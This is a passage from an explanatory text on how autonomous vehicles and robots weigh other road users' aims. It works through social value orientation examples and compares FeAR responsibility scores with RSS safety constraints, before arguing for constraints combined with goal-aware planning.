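| Action | Robot's delay | Her delay if she wants to cross | Her delay if she is waiting for a bus |
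|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 s | 8 s | 0 s |
| Y | 4 s | 0 s | 2 s |

If she wants to cross, a selfish robot chooses X, but a robot at 45° chooses Y, because X has a utility of 0.71 × (−9) = −6.4 and Y has 0.71 × (−4) = −2.8. The robot switches to Y at about 21°, so it doesn't have to be very generous. If she is waiting for a bus, X is better for both of them, so the robot chooses it at any angle from 0° to 90°.

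Unlike FeAR, this method can select the helpful action, because R_other contains her aim. The angle φ only sets how much weight the robot gives to R_other. A robot with a generous φ can do worse than a selfish one if it is wrong about what she wants. For example, if a robot at 45° wrongly infers that the woman at the bus stop wants to cross, it chooses Y, which delays it by three seconds and makes her step aside unnecessarily.

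Research on responsibility has some links to research on helpful driving. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) cites Schwarting and colleagues, and work on courteous and altruistic cars, alongside the two methods that learn from recordings who gives way. Leung, who helped develop both methods, also wrote a 2024 paper with Geldenbott on prosocial robot planning, which means planning that benefits others as well as the robot. The paper's title also refers to legibility, which means moving in a way that shows others what the robot is about to do.

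Legibility matters because people can only use room they know about. Suppose a car slows down for a pedestrian and flashes its lights to show it has seen her. Slowing down may give her more options and the car a negative FeAR score. The flash doesn't affect the score because it changes nobody's path, although it may persuade her to cross. The basic RSS rules don't account for signals either, though Hasuo suggests that a car that signals a manoeuvre should make sure other drivers have noticed.

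Yielding can also be unhelpful. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) lists courteous, non-threatening driving as a way to gain trust, but also lists avoiding harsh braking and needless yielding. A car that stops for everyone near a kerb delays its passengers and the traffic behind it, even though most of those people may not want to cross. To yield only when needed, the car has to estimate what the person at the kerb wants.

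### The case for keeping to constraints

All this might suggest that RSS and FeAR should have included other people's aims from the start. There are good reasons why they didn't.

Limits on restricting others are easier to combine than duties to help them. Under the basic proper response, a car in a single lane can satisfy several upper limits on its acceleration by keeping to the lowest one, but a duty to help may set a minimum instead. If helping the driver behind requires accelerating at 1 m/s² or more, and the car ahead requires braking at 4 m/s² or more, the car cannot do both. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected a duty to speed up for a fast car behind for this reason. The fifth rule avoids the problem only because it does not apply when the manoeuvre would conflict with a proper response to somebody else.

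Constraints also require less information than helping people does. A car can measure a gap and compare it with a formula, and an investigator can check the result afterwards, but nobody can measure what a pedestrian wants. To prove that a car always helps people, an engineer would first have to prove that it always guesses their aims correctly, which is hopeless. People affected by a wrong guess also usually had no say in it.

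Misplaced help can be dangerous as well as annoying. Suppose a car on a road with two lanes in the same direction stops to let a pedestrian cross, and a car in the other lane keeps going. If the first driver waves her across, she may walk in front of the second car. A planner that considers only her wish to cross would make the same mistake. FeAR wouldn't count crossing as one of her options, since it would lead to a collision with the second car, so it wouldn't credit the first car with making crossing possible. In this case, FeAR judges the situation better than the planner does, even though it ignores her aim.

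These are strong reasons not to replace constraints with good intentions, but a planner can use both. It can discard every trajectory that breaks the RSS rules and then use something like social value orientation to choose among the rest. In the simplex architecture Hasuo describes, the safety proof holds whatever the planner does, even if the planner relies on guesses about what pedestrians want. In situations the rules cover, a wrong guess may waste somebody's time, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee against collisions.

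FeAR is less suitable as the outer limit. If a planner forbids every action that scores above 0.4 towards anyone, the robot cannot choose Y, and the pedestrian can't cross until the robot has passed. A limit on lost options can stop a vehicle from helping someone, because helping a person do one thing sometimes means blocking several things she had no intention of doing. A limit on collisions rarely has this effect, since people almost always want to avoid being hit.
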